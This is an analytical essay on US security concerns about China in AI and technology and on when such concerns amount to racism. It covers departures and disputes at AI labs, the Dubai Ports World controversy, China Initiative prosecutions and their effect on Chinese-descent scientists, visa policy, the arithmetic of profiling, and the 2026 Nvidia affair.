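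Yao (2025), in *My infant year as an AI researcher*, attributes about 40% of his decision to leave Anthropic to its "anti-china statements". He objected especially to a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". This must be the statement of 4 September, which uses the phrase "adversarial nations like China". He gave few details about the other 60% because it involved internal information. He also didn't want his view of the field to come from a single laboratory. On 29 September he joined Google DeepMind.

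Tencent's chief AI scientist, the former OpenAI researcher with the AGI ambitions, is also called Yao Shunyu. Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026) confirms that they are different people. Anyone who confuses them could easily conclude, wrongly, that Anthropic's statements drove a leading researcher to a Chinese company.

Yao complained about Anthropic's statements about China and did not mention the ownership test. Most of the September statement is about companies and the laws that bind them, but "adversarial nations" describes a whole country as an enemy. Anthropic could have written "the Chinese government" without weakening the rule. Yao believed that most of his colleagues would disagree with the wording, and he still recommended Anthropic to physicists who wanted to move into AI. Amodei's essay four months later was more careful, criticizing the Communist Party and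 expressing admiration for the Chinese people. Nothing suggests that Yao's departure led to this change.

One resignation is very weak evidence that such statements drive researchers away from a company. The 40% is Yao's own impression of his motives, and he might have left for the other reasons alone. Researchers who were equally offended but stayed, or who left without explaining why, don't appear in the public record, so we can't tell whether he was typical. Figures on how many researchers Anthropic hires and loses would be better evidence. Yao also moved to another American company, so his case isn't evidence that harsh language about China leads researchers to move there.

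## A security memo at OpenAI and the charge of racism

Yao Shunyu thought Anthropic used needlessly hostile language about China. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he faced a harsher complaint while he was a researcher at OpenAI. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights or training methods. He says a human resources employee told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

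Aschenbrenner told this story in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. He first showed the memo to a few colleagues and managers, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later the company had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board apparently pressed OpenAI's leaders about security, and the leaders were unhappy with him. An HR employee gave him an official warning for going to the board and called his worry racist and unconstructive.

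OpenAI told its staff that it had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. He says the leak was a document of ideas about future safety measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing a sensitive detail, and that colleagues did this all the time. He also says OpenAI told him it would only have given him a warning if it had not already warned him over the memo.

OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated his concerns but that they "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. She also rejected his description of the security incident, which she said OpenAI had "addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company", according to CryptoSlate. In these statements she neither confirmed nor denied the remark about racism.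 OpenAI did not comment for Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

### What rests on his word alone

Outsiders can check some of the story. Two people familiar with the matter told the New York Times that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff that April but kept the breach from the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known links to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security, and they did not inform the FBI. The Star also reports that Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo about theft by China and other adversaries.

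The dates seem to conflict. If OpenAI told its board about the breach before Aschenbrenner joined, it can't have happened a few weeks after he wrote a memo there. He may have meant a later incident, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

Only Aschenbrenner has described the HR warning, the remark about racism and what OpenAI told him when it fired him. Neither side has published the memo or the warning. He was also paraphrasing the remark, and the exact words matter because it would be silly to call worrying about Chinese spies racist, but it might be reasonable to say that a passage in the memo would sound racist to Chinese colleagues. An angry employee could easily remember the milder remark as the harsher one.

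Aschenbrenner had something to gain from the story. In a profile for Fortune, Goldman (2025) describes how he launched an AI hedge fund at about the same time, along with a long essay on what America stood to lose if it fell behind China. Some former colleagues remembered him as abrasive, and he admits he could have been more diplomatic. But he also says he turned down almost $1 million in OpenAI shares rather than sign an agreement that could have limited what he said.

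Such disputes are hard to judge from outside. OpenAI again spoke of a "breach of trust" when it fired three safety researchers who had criticised it, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026).

HR may have been worried about the law. Federal and California law forbid OpenAI to turn people away because of their nationality, and by some measures China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers. A company that treated them as potential spies would soon be in legal and practical trouble. But nothing Aschenbrenner proposed to Patel singles out Chinese staff. He wants isolated computers, guards and strict security clearances for employees in general, although people with relatives in China tend to find clearances harder to get.

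In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the charge of racism "totally absurd", but noted that readers had heard only one side. He is right if the memo was what Aschenbrenner says it was. HR would have had a much better case if the memo recommended screening employees by origin.

### Four things the charge can mean

A person who calls a security worry racist may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

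| What the critic may mean | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| The speaker's motive is racial | How the speaker treats similar cases that involve other people |
| The language draws on racial stereotypes | The words themselves and their history |
| The policy falls unequally by ancestry | Records of whom it affects |
| The worry is false | What the foreign government does, and how good the security is |

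Whether China is trying to steal OpenAI's secrets doesn't depend on Aschenbrenner's reasons for bringing it up. People often show that a speaker used a stereotype and then talk as if they had shown that there was nothing to worry about. Aschenbrenner reminded Patel of February 2020, when, as he tells it, New York's mayor encouraged people to go out to shows and dismissed fear of Covid as racism. Many Asian Americans did suffer abuse over the virus, which was also about to fill New York's hospitals.

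A racial motive matters when listeners have to rely on the speaker's judgement. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a spy works at a laboratory. A careful security officer would raise the alarm 80% of the time if there were a spy and 10% of the time if there were not.

- Chance of a spy and an alarm: 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08.
- Chance of no spy and an alarm: 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09.
- Chance of a spy once the officer has raised the alarm: 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09) = about 47%.

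A prejudiced officer who suspects every Chinese colleague might raise the alarm 90% of the time if there were a spy and 80% of the time if there were not. The same calculation then gives 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.72), or about 11%. His alarm is almost worthless as evidence, but the laboratory still faces the 10% risk it faced before he spoke, so it should keep its doors locked.

If Aschenbrenner describes his memo accurately, the board could have checked its claims without trusting his instincts about anyone. It could have hired a security firm to try to steal the weights, and the result would not have depended on his motives.

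A stereotype weakens an argument only if the argument depends on it. If a writer warns that "the Chinese" will steal a model, a reader can substitute "China's Ministry of State Security" and see whether the warning still makes sense. A warning about hacking probably will, but a claim that engineers of Chinese descent are naturally loyal to Beijing will not, because it is based entirely on the stereotype.

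Aschenbrenner told Patel that China threatens people's families to make them cooperate. If so, it makes some sense to check staff who have close relatives in China, but nearly everyone checked will be of Chinese descent.

Unequal treatment can also create misleading evidence. Imagine two groups of 10,000 engineers, each with ten thieves. If investigators check half of the first group and a twentieth of the second, they will find about five thieves in the first and usually one or none in the second. Anyone who looks only at the arrests will think the first group is ten times as dishonest as the second, and may call for more checks on it.

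The evidence mostly supports Aschenbrenner's worry about security. A hacker, apparently acting alone, had already got into OpenAI's internal messages. Aschenbrenner also mentioned a man prosecutors had charged with stealing AI code by copying it into Apple's Notes app and exporting it as a PDF. In June 2024, Microsoft's president testified to Congress about Chinese hackers who had used the company's systems to attack federal networks.

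It was less clear how much harm a theft would do. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the New York Times that the theft of the company's latest model would probably not be hugely harmful. Aschenbrenner more or less agreed about the models of the time, telling Patel that the theft of GPT-4's weights would hardly matter. But he worried about the theft of OpenAI's research secrets and of the much stronger models he expected within a few years.

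Even if Aschenbrenner was right about the danger, his memo could have been unfair to Chinese colleagues, because a laboratory with a real spy problem can still insult or punish innocent people.

### How Americans write about an AI race with China

The best-known academic study of racial language in this debate is *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) by Kerry McInerney, a researcher in AI ethics. It argues that American talk of an "AI arms race" revives the "Yellow Peril", an old Western fear of invasion or domination by Asian peoples.

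In 2022 and 2023 McInerney received daily Google alerts for eight search phrases, such as "AI arms race" and "China US tech competition". She skimmed the headlines, chose relevant articles, mostly from American media, and added them to a timeline for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. She then looked for the assumptions about race behind the articles' wording. She doesn't say how many articles she collected or how many used the language she describes, so we can't learn from her study how common that language is. Several of her main quotations date from 2017 to 2021, before she set up the alerts, so she probably found them some other way.

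McInerney found three patterns. Some writers and officials describe the competition as a clash of civilisations between a Judeo-Christian West and a Confucian China. Some treat Asian technology as a threat to American power in itself, as many Americans treated Japanese technology in the 1980s. Others treat Chinese people, including those in the United States, as extensions of the Chinese state. One of her examples is a 2021 Senate bill that would have denied Chinese citizens visas for graduate study in science and engineering. The bill's criterion was nationality, but she thinks it followed the same racial logic as the laws that once kept Chinese immigrants out of the country.

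Her most convincing example is a 2019 article by the journalist Craig Smith. He suggested that China's advantage in AI might go back to Confucius, whose philosophy taught people to respect a strong central authority. He added that Chinese citizens accept limits on their liberties "with a docility that surprises Western observers". This is a stereotype and a poor explanation. Taiwan and South Korea share much of China's Confucian heritage, but their people overturned dictatorships and now vote freely. Chinese citizens have an obvious reason to keep quiet, since the police may arrest them if they don't.

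Other examples are weaker. McInerney reads a columnist's phrase about America's "animal spirits" as part of a biological picture of competing races, but economists have long used it to mean confidence and drive. She also discusses comparisons with Sputnik and the Manhattan Project, and talk of a contest that only one side can win. Americans used similar language about the Soviet Union, whose leaders were white. A comparison with recent articles about Russian AI would have helped separate hostility towards a rival from hostility towards Asians.

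McInerney can reply that she was not trying to expose racist individuals. She treats race mainly as a set of inherited assumptions and power structures, which a writer can reproduce without disliking anyone. Her study therefore provides evidence that some of the language is racialised, but little evidence about any particular speaker's motive.

She calls criticism of the Chinese government's abuses in Xinjiang important and necessary, and in an earlier essay for the AI Now Institute she described concern about its use of AI for surveillance as urgent. She asks writers to explain Chinese policy through politics and economics instead of ancient culture, and to stop confusing Chinese people with their government. A security official could follow this advice without relaxing any security measures.

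### Tests for a racial motive

One way to test for a racial motive is to compare how much someone worries about different countries. Russia is a hostile dictatorship with a mostly white population, while Taiwan is a democracy whose people are mostly of Chinese descent. Someone who fears hostile dictatorships should worry about Russian spies and much less about Taiwanese ones, and someone who distrusts people of Chinese descent would do the opposite. Singapore is also useful because most of its people are ethnically Chinese and its elections are less free than Taiwan's, but it is on good terms with Washington. A person who mainly fears America's rivals shouldn't worry much about it.

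Aschenbrenner does well on this test. He told Patel that the largest AI data centres should be in the United States or allied democracies, and asked, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" He had also heard, though he had not seen the plan himself, that OpenAI's leaders once planned to start a bidding war for advanced AI between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. He objected to selling to Russia as well as China. He used a Soviet defector's memoir to show how ruthless state espionage can be. Aschenbrenner's own family had lived under the East German dictatorship, which imprisoned his great-grandmother's son.

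All this suggests he fears dictatorships wherever they are. But he gave the interview after the HR warning, so he had a good reason to present his worry that way. What he wrote in 2023 would be better evidence.

The test also has weaknesses. China has leading AI companies and Russia doesn't, so a person with no prejudice could reasonably spend far more time on China. And somebody might like Taiwan because it stands up to Beijing, yet still distrust a Chinese American colleague. A better test for that kind of prejudice is whether they would suspect an American engineer of Russian or Irish descent on the same evidence.

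Japan in the 1980s was a democracy and an American ally, so fear of a hostile dictatorship can't explain the alarm about its technology. Competition from Japanese carmakers explains part of it, but not why two men from the American car industry beat Vincent Chin to death in Detroit in 1982, in an attack that McInerney links to anger over lost jobs. Chin was a Chinese American draughtsman and had nothing to do with Japanese cars.

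Another test is whether someone who fears theft can name safeguards that would satisfy them, such as an independent inspection or a change of ownership. If they reject every safeguard and can't say why, they may be objecting to the people involved. The remedy they propose is also revealing, because dismissing Chinese engineers, unlike better encryption, leaves the files open to everyone else.

A speaker's own ancestry is a poor guide to whether a statement is racist. In *Expressing (distorted) dissent against the Party-state out of internalised racism on X*, Peng and colleagues (2026) discuss a post by an influencer, a self-described Chinese immigrant, who called on the US government to deport Chinese immigrants who seemed to support the Communist Party. The researchers regard the post as internalised racism. The proposal would make Chinese immigrants prove their loyalty in a way that nobody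 else has to, even though the influencer could say that it targeted a political view.

### Dubai Ports World

In early 2006 DP World, a port operator owned by the government of Dubai, was buying the British company P&O for $6.8 billion. Dubai is one of the UAE's seven emirates. P&O ran terminals at six major American ports, including New York, Baltimore and Miami, and members of Congress from both parties objected to DP World taking them over.

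In *Remarks on Dubai Ports World*, Bush (2006) called the sale a private transaction that the government had to review for national security risks. He threatened to veto any attempt by Congress to block it. Media Matters' *Wash. Post, USA Today obscured and misstated lawmakers' criticism of Dubai Ports deal* reports that he also told reporters he didn't understand why a British company could operate the ports "but not a company from the Middle East". The Associated Press took him to be implying that opponents might be prejudiced against Arabs. *UAE Port Deal Brings Charges of Islamophobia* reports that people in the UAE variously blamed ignorance, election-year posturing and Islamophobia.

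Some of the opposition was plainly prejudiced. In The Nation's *The Truth About Dubya and Dubai*, a spokeswoman for the Arab-American Anti-Discrimination Committee said her inbox was full of emails telling Arabs to "stay away". Frank Lautenberg, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, spoke of an Arab "occupation" and said that America would no more transfer a terminal to Dubai than to the Devil. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Dubai Ports World Controversy* describes such language as bordering on racism. Lautenberg defended himself by pointing out that the UAE had not supported American policy towards Israel and Iran, a complaint about its government that he could have made without the word "Arab".

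Other senators had more specific reasons. Oxford Business Group's *Senate Revolt* lists allegations that smugglers had moved weapons through Emirati ports and that al-Qaida had moved money through Emirati banks. Both would be relevant to a port operator if true. Senators also said several of the September 11 hijackers came from the UAE, but this is much weaker evidence about DP World because the company had no part in the attacks.

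The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2006) answered that the Coast Guard and the customs service would still be in charge of port security, and called the UAE a friend and ally. This addressed the worry that Dubai would be guarding American harbours, but it addressed fears of infiltration less fully, since a terminal operator hires staff and knows a great deal about how cargo moves.

Bush's comparison with Britain was a rough test for racial motive, but the two companies differed in too many ways. P&O was a private British company, while DP World was an Arab company wholly owned by a government, and senators had complaints about its country's record. Danish and Singaporean companies also operated in American ports, but no government wholly owned them either. A private Emirati company or a state-owned Norwegian one would have made a better comparison.

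The closest real comparison may be APL, the Singaporean operator. Singapore's state investment company, Temasek, majority-owned APL's parent, yet APL's American terminals caused nothing like the protest over DP World. State ownership alone therefore probably doesn't explain the reaction. Prejudice may account for much of the difference, but so may the UAE's record and the September 11 attacks less than five years earlier.

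DP World agreed to a further 45-day investigation, according to NTI, a security think tank. A House committee voted 62 to 2 to block the deal before the investigation finished. Members who wanted to know whether the sale was safe could have waited a few weeks. Prejudice or election-year politics could explain their impatience equally well. Bush's approval rating in a CBS poll fell from 42% in January to 34% in March. MERIP, a Middle East research organisation, blames the port deal for the fall, although the violence in Iraq was also getting much worse. DP World gave up that March and agreed to transfer its American terminals to an American owner.

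By July 2026 the UAE's government agencies could buy advanced American AI chips without a licence. The main American critics of that decision have talked about China, weak conditions and the Trump family's business interests, and have hardly mentioned Arabs or terrorism. Emiratis' ancestry did not change between 2006 and 2026, so at least some of the fear in 2006 must have come from the politics of the time.

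## The China Initiative and the Nvidia affair: when suspicion falls on people

DP World escaped the row over its American terminals by giving them up. After the Justice Department launched its China Initiative on 1 November 2018, many scientists of Chinese descent in the United States came to fear falling under suspicion, with no similar way to end it.

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative to stop the Chinese government and its agents from stealing American technology and trade secrets. In *Criminalizing China*, Lewis quotes Attorney General Jeff Sessions at the launch: "Enough is enough. We're not going to take it anymore." In February 2020, FBI director Christopher Wray reported about a thousand investigations of attempted technology theft by China. That June, he cited more than 2,000 investigations that led back to the Chinese government. The second figure may cover a wider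 range of conduct, so the number of theft investigations may not have doubled in four months.

### Whom the prosecutors charged

The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so MIT Technology Review built its own database from press releases and court records. By December 2021 it had found 77 cases against 148 people, of whom 130 (88%) were of Chinese heritage. Those 130 included American citizens and people from Taiwan and Southeast Asia as well as citizens of China. After the magazine sent the department questions, the department removed 39 defendants from its web page about the initiative.

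Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, a 1996 law against stealing trade secrets, whether for a foreign government or for profit. Another 23 concerned what the department called research integrity. Prosecutors typically accused a scientist of hiding a Chinese job, a Chinese grant or a place in a talent programme, a state scheme that pays researchers to move or return to a country. Taking the job was usually legal, but prosecutors alleged that leaving it off a form was a crime.

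Of the 148 people, 53 had seen their cases end, and 40 of those, about 75%, had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. American federal prosecutors usually convict around nine defendants in ten, so the initiative did badly. The conviction rate across all 148 people, 27%, understates the prosecutors' success because the other 95 still faced charges, and 71 of those were missing or in places that would not extradite them.

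Several of the research cases collapsed. Yu (2024) reports in *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* that a court dismissed all charges against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, on 20 January 2022. Prosecutors had accused him of not fully disclosing his ties to China in his research grant applications. They dropped the case after officials at the Energy Department, which had funded him, said that its form had not required him to report those ties. They never charged him with spying, but he said afterwards that "you're treated like a spy".

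Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was tried for hiding a part-time post at a university in Beijing. An FBI agent admitted in court that he had wrongly told Hu's employer that Hu worked for the Chinese military. The jury could not agree, and a judge acquitted Hu in September 2021. Prosecutors did convict Charles Lieber, a white Harvard chemist, of lying about his paid work for a Chinese university. Ancestry was therefore not all that drew their attention, although Lieber was one of very few white defendants.

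### What the share of Chinese defendants can show

The share of Economic Espionage Act defendants with Chinese names began rising well before the China Initiative. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, sorted defendants by name because court records rarely give their race. From 1997 to 2009, 17% had Chinese names. After 2009, 52% did, while the share with other Asian names stayed at 9%.

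A rise like this could mean that prosecutors had become more suspicious of Chinese people, or that China was stealing more. CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists 152 incidents in its *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) and dates 74% of them to 2010 or later. It warns that part of the increase may come from better reporting, because the US government became more willing to blame China publicly. Investigators also find more crime wherever they look harder, so neither count shows how much of the rise was real. The Cardozo article acknowledges that its data can't rule out different rates of offending.

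The outcomes of prosecutions are more revealing. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) examined them for the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. It covered 384 individual defendants in 253 cases from 1996 to 2021, according to SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, a summary from Stanford University. More than 20% of the defendants of Chinese descent were never convicted of any crime, compared with 11% of those of Western descent, as South China Morning Post's *US espionage prosecutions ‘discriminatory’ against Chinese and Asian defendants* reports.

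If prosecutors had demanded equally strong evidence against everyone, the two percentages should have been closer. The gap suggests that they brought weaker cases against people with Chinese names. Defendants who fled to China before trial could produce a similar gap if they counted as unconvicted. Names are also an imperfect guide to ancestry, since a defendant called Lee might be Chinese, Korean or English. The gap is still better evidence of unequal treatment than the 88% in MIT Technology Review's database. Fair prosecutors would also produce a high figure there if Beijing mostly recruited people of Chinese descent.

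### The government's defence

The Justice Department reviewed the initiative and ended it on 23 February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who oversaw national security cases, explained why in a speech (Olsen, 2022, *Countering Nation-State Threats*). He believed real security concerns had driven the prosecutions. But he thought grouping them under a "China" label had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department set a lower standard for cases linked to that country, or viewed people with Chinese ties differently. He also worried that fear of prosecution was discouraging scientists.

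Olsen therefore cleared his department of a racial motive without saying whether people of Chinese descent had been treated worse. The department was judging its own conduct, and his speech gave no figures on ancestry. But he changed how prosecutors handled research cases. His division would supervise those cases, look for evidence of intent and of harm to national security, and consider whether a civil penalty would be enough. A scientist who voluntarily corrected an incomplete form would be less likely to face charges.

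Olsen was firm about the threat itself. He said the department had prosecuted four espionage cases involving China in recent years and had caught Chinese agents stealing everything from semiconductor technology to specially developed seeds. In 2020, the department had said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. The initiative's clearest success was the 2021 conviction of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese Ministry of State Security officer who had tried to obtain jet engine technology from GE Aviation. A judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

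The best-known AI case came after the initiative had ended. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who had worked at Google, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding was the engineer Aschenbrenner had cited for copying files into Apple's Notes app. He took more than 1,000 confidential files about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI, while secretly starting his own AI company in China. He had also applied to a Chinese talent programme.

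*From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by ITIF, another Washington think tank, argues that insiders like Ding are part of an elaborate Chinese espionage system that also uses hacking and research collaborations. It acknowledges that researchers changing countries is a normal and even useful part of innovation.

Ding's conviction shows that the danger to AI companies is real. It does little to justify the cases about grant forms, because Ding copied secret files and Chen did not. It also shows that prosecutors could pursue a serious case of Chinese espionage without a programme named after China.

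### Attempts to bring the initiative back

Some Republicans in Congress wanted the programme restored. According to Samson (2026), in *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*, the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 in September 2025 for a spending package whose accompanying report directed the Justice Department to revive the initiative's policies. Tom Cole, an Oklahoma Republican, defended the provision as necessary to counter China.

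Two Democrats, Representative Judy Chu and Senator Mazie Hirono, asked the committees to drop the proposal to revive the China Initiative. The text they quote would have set up a Justice Department office to counter Chinese espionage and influence aimed at businesses, research institutions and universities. More than 80 Asian American organisations also objected, arguing that the old programme had diverted resources from countering real espionage to pursuing people with a "nexus to China", as NextShark's *Trump's China Initiative could soon make a comeback* reports. Chemistry World's *Bid to resurrect US government's controversial 'China Initiative' fails* reports that the opponents included more than 1,000 professors, scientists and supporters of higher education.

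In January 2026, lawmakers removed the provision from the spending bill, which became law on 23 January (Asian American Scholar Forum, *Chemistry World Features AASF & Board Member Professor Gang Chen*, 2026).

Investigations may be increasing anyway. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who represented Chen, told an online panel in June 2026 that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0" (Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). He described a large rise in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China, including searches of homes and questioning at the border. Most had not led to charges, though a researcher whose home has been searched may suffer even without one. Fisher sees the people who need a defence lawyer, so he can't tell from his own cases how large the rise is.

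### What fear did to scientists

Prosecutors charged fewer than 150 people, but the fear spread to many more researchers. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, and published the results in the journal PNAS in 2023. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid of conducting research and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

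These percentages probably overstate the fear among all Chinese American academics. The survey came from the Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned against the initiative, and frightened people had more reason to answer it. Many people who consider leaving also end up staying.

So Xie and colleagues also counted departures, using the addresses that scientists of Chinese descent gave on their papers. The number who gave up an American affiliation for a foreign one rose from 900 in 2010 to over 2,600 in 2021. It grew by about 75% after 2018, or roughly 20% a year, compared with about 7% a year before that. The timing fits the initiative, but the count can't separate its effect from that of the pandemic, which began in the same period, or of the better laboratories and pay that Chinese universities were offering.

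Other researchers used comparison groups to get around this problem. From 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, pressed universities to investigate scientists with undisclosed foreign ties. These inquiries were separate from the criminal cases, and 103 scientists had lost their jobs by 2023, according to the journal Science. Ruixue Jia and colleagues followed more than 113,000 American life scientists from 2010 to 2021. After the investigations began, the productivity of scientists who had worked with colleagues in China fell relative to that of scientists who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. The difference was larger when Jia's team gave more weight to influential papers. Both groups lived through the pandemic, which makes it a less likely explanation, although Covid may have disrupted work with China more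 than work with Europe.

Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues also studied students, and their main figures stop before the pandemic. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enter an American PhD programme. Those who enrolled were 4% less likely to stay in the country after graduating. In both cases more of them went to other English-speaking countries. The study also links anti-Chinese feeling in the United States to a fall of 2% to 6% in the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists there. It measures the effect of worsening relations in general, including tariffs and political rhetoric, so the China Initiative accounts for only part of that effect.

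This harm is directly relevant to AI because American laboratories rely heavily on researchers born in China. A programme meant to keep technology out of China could help China if it frightened enough of these researchers into going back.

### Visas

Visa rules affect more people than prosecutions do. In 2018 the State Department began limiting some Chinese graduate students in fields such as robotics and aviation to one-year visas. In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", its policy of using civilian research for the armed forces. President Biden kept the ban. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, estimated in 2021 that the ban could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the about 19,000 Chinese students who would otherwise start graduate study in science and engineering each year.

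The 2020 ban applies only to Chinese citizens who have studied or worked at certain institutions, which makes it easier to defend than a ban on all Chinese students. It is still crude, because a university with military laboratories also trains people who never enter them, and the government has not published a full list of the institutions covered.

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio went further and promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Three months later Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. A student choosing a five-year PhD programme has to guess which of these policies will apply when it ends. The number of Chinese students at American universities fell 29%, from about 373,000 in the 2019–20 academic year to 266,000 in 2024–25, partly because of the pandemic.

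### Why a higher rate does not justify suspecting everyone

Even if people of one ancestry were more likely to be foreign agents, little would follow from it. For example, in a hypothetical country, 25 of the 500,000 researchers secretly work for a foreign government.

| | Researchers of one ancestry | All other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Foreign agents | 20 | 5 |
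| Rate | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 80,000 |

The rate in the first group is 16 times as high (80,000 ÷ 5,000). A security service that suspected everyone in that group would still be wrong about 99,980 of 100,000 people, or 99.98%. It would also miss the five agents in the second group, who make up a fifth of all the agents.

Now suppose the service instead checks all 500,000 researchers for behaviour like that in Ding's case, such as moving large numbers of secret files to a private account. If the check catches 80% of agents and wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent people, it will flag 20 agents and about 2,500 innocent people. Suspecting everyone in the first group would also cover 20 agents, but 40 times as many innocent people.

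A defender of profiling could answer that the service should use both. The check flags 516 people in the first group, of whom 16, or about 3%, are agents. It flags roughly 2,004 in the second group, of whom only four, or 0.2%, are agents. A service with time to investigate only 500 people would find many more agents by choosing from those flagged in the first group.

That argument works only while the foreign government keeps recruiting in the same way. If it learned that nobody investigates the second group, it could recruit there with little risk to its agents. Recruiters can be flexible, as the Saudi government was when it had both an American citizen and a Saudi working for it at Twitter. Profiling also makes innocent people in the first group less willing to report suspicious contacts, and they are the people a foreign service is most likely to approach. Olsen made a similar point when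 he said lost trust was alienating the communities Beijing targets.

Real figures show a similar pattern, though they concern birthplace, not ancestry. Cato Institute's *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* counts 1,485 identified spies on American soil from 1990 to 2019, whether they worked for a country or a company. Of these, 890 were born abroad and 583 in the United States. Immigrants made up roughly an eighth of the population, so their rate of spying was much higher, but a service that watched only immigrants would have missed 39% of the spies. Cato supports continuing to exclude suspected spies but concludes that the danger does not justify a ban on immigration from China.

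### Jensen Huang's resignation

Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and had run it for more than 30 years, resigned on 12 November 2026. Press reports had linked him to a Chinese businesswoman with alleged ties to Chinese intelligence, and Nvidia had been investigating the relationship (Revell, Kazin and Betz (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation*). The businesswoman was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips.

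Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. According to *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026), the board said it had determined, after hearing from senior US officials, that his return posed no national security risk. President Trump and Vice-President Vance had both reportedly pressed for his return.

Nobody has publicly established that the businesswoman was a spy. The Associated Press reported on 19 November that the Justice Department had not found sufficient evidence that she was (ABC News, *Asian American women feel the impact of Nvidia CEO affair scandal*, 2026). A week later, Reuters said it had been unable to reach her or confirm any links to Chinese intelligence (AsiaOne, *How the Trump administration determined Jensen Huang is not a national security threat*, 2026). American spy agencies had gathered information on her, and the New York Times reported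 that she had been in touch with a senior Chinese intelligence official for more than a year. Such contact is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that she passed anything on. Beijing said the allegation that its intelligence services had targeted Huang was unsubstantiated.

Huang told a House panel on 1 December that he had never given her confidential or sensitive information (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*, 2026). Justice Department officials had no evidence that he had, but they had never formally investigated him, and there was no counterintelligence inquiry into him. According to AsiaOne, they relied on continuing investigations of two Nvidia customers, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro Computer, in which Nvidia had cooperated and was not a target. Investigators tracing missing servers are more likely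 to notice a false shipping record than a private conversation, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring about what Huang might have said.

Trump said Huang had been "exonerated". His attorney general, Todd Blanche, said more cautiously on 6 December that he had no evidence of a crime by anyone at Nvidia, but that prosecutors would bring charges if they found some (Ma (2026), in *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'*). Nvidia had delayed its quarterly report while it examined whether the relationship had led anyone to violate American law, so the board had brought Huang back before the company finished its own inquiry.

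### The questions in Congress

Members of Congress were at least as interested in Nvidia's chips as in the spying allegation. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, raised reports that companies had diverted chips to Chinese-owned firms and that Chinese developers were remotely using other chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The November export rules address some of these practices. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for years to increase Nvidia's profits, and asked why the government had let him.

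Huang has said he does not believe Megaspeed diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, 2026). The Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee saw "willful blindness" in his testimony (CBS News, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*, 2026). Investigators can test Huang's belief by comparing Nvidia's sales records with the servers in Megaspeed's data centres, without deciding whether the former executive was a spy.

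Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *US politicians push stricter chip curbs on China amid Jensen Huang's return* (2026) dismissed the security concerns as excuses for containing China. They are partly right about the aim, since many members of Congress openly want to limit China's AI industry. But trade records had pointed to large-scale smuggling well before the scandal, so concern about diversion is more than an excuse.

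### What Asian Americans feared

Huang had inspired many Asian Americans in the technology industry. KQED's *For Some Asian Americans in Tech, Nvidia Scandal Ignites Fears of Blame* (2026) reports their worry that people who had nothing to do with the case would be suspected of espionage.

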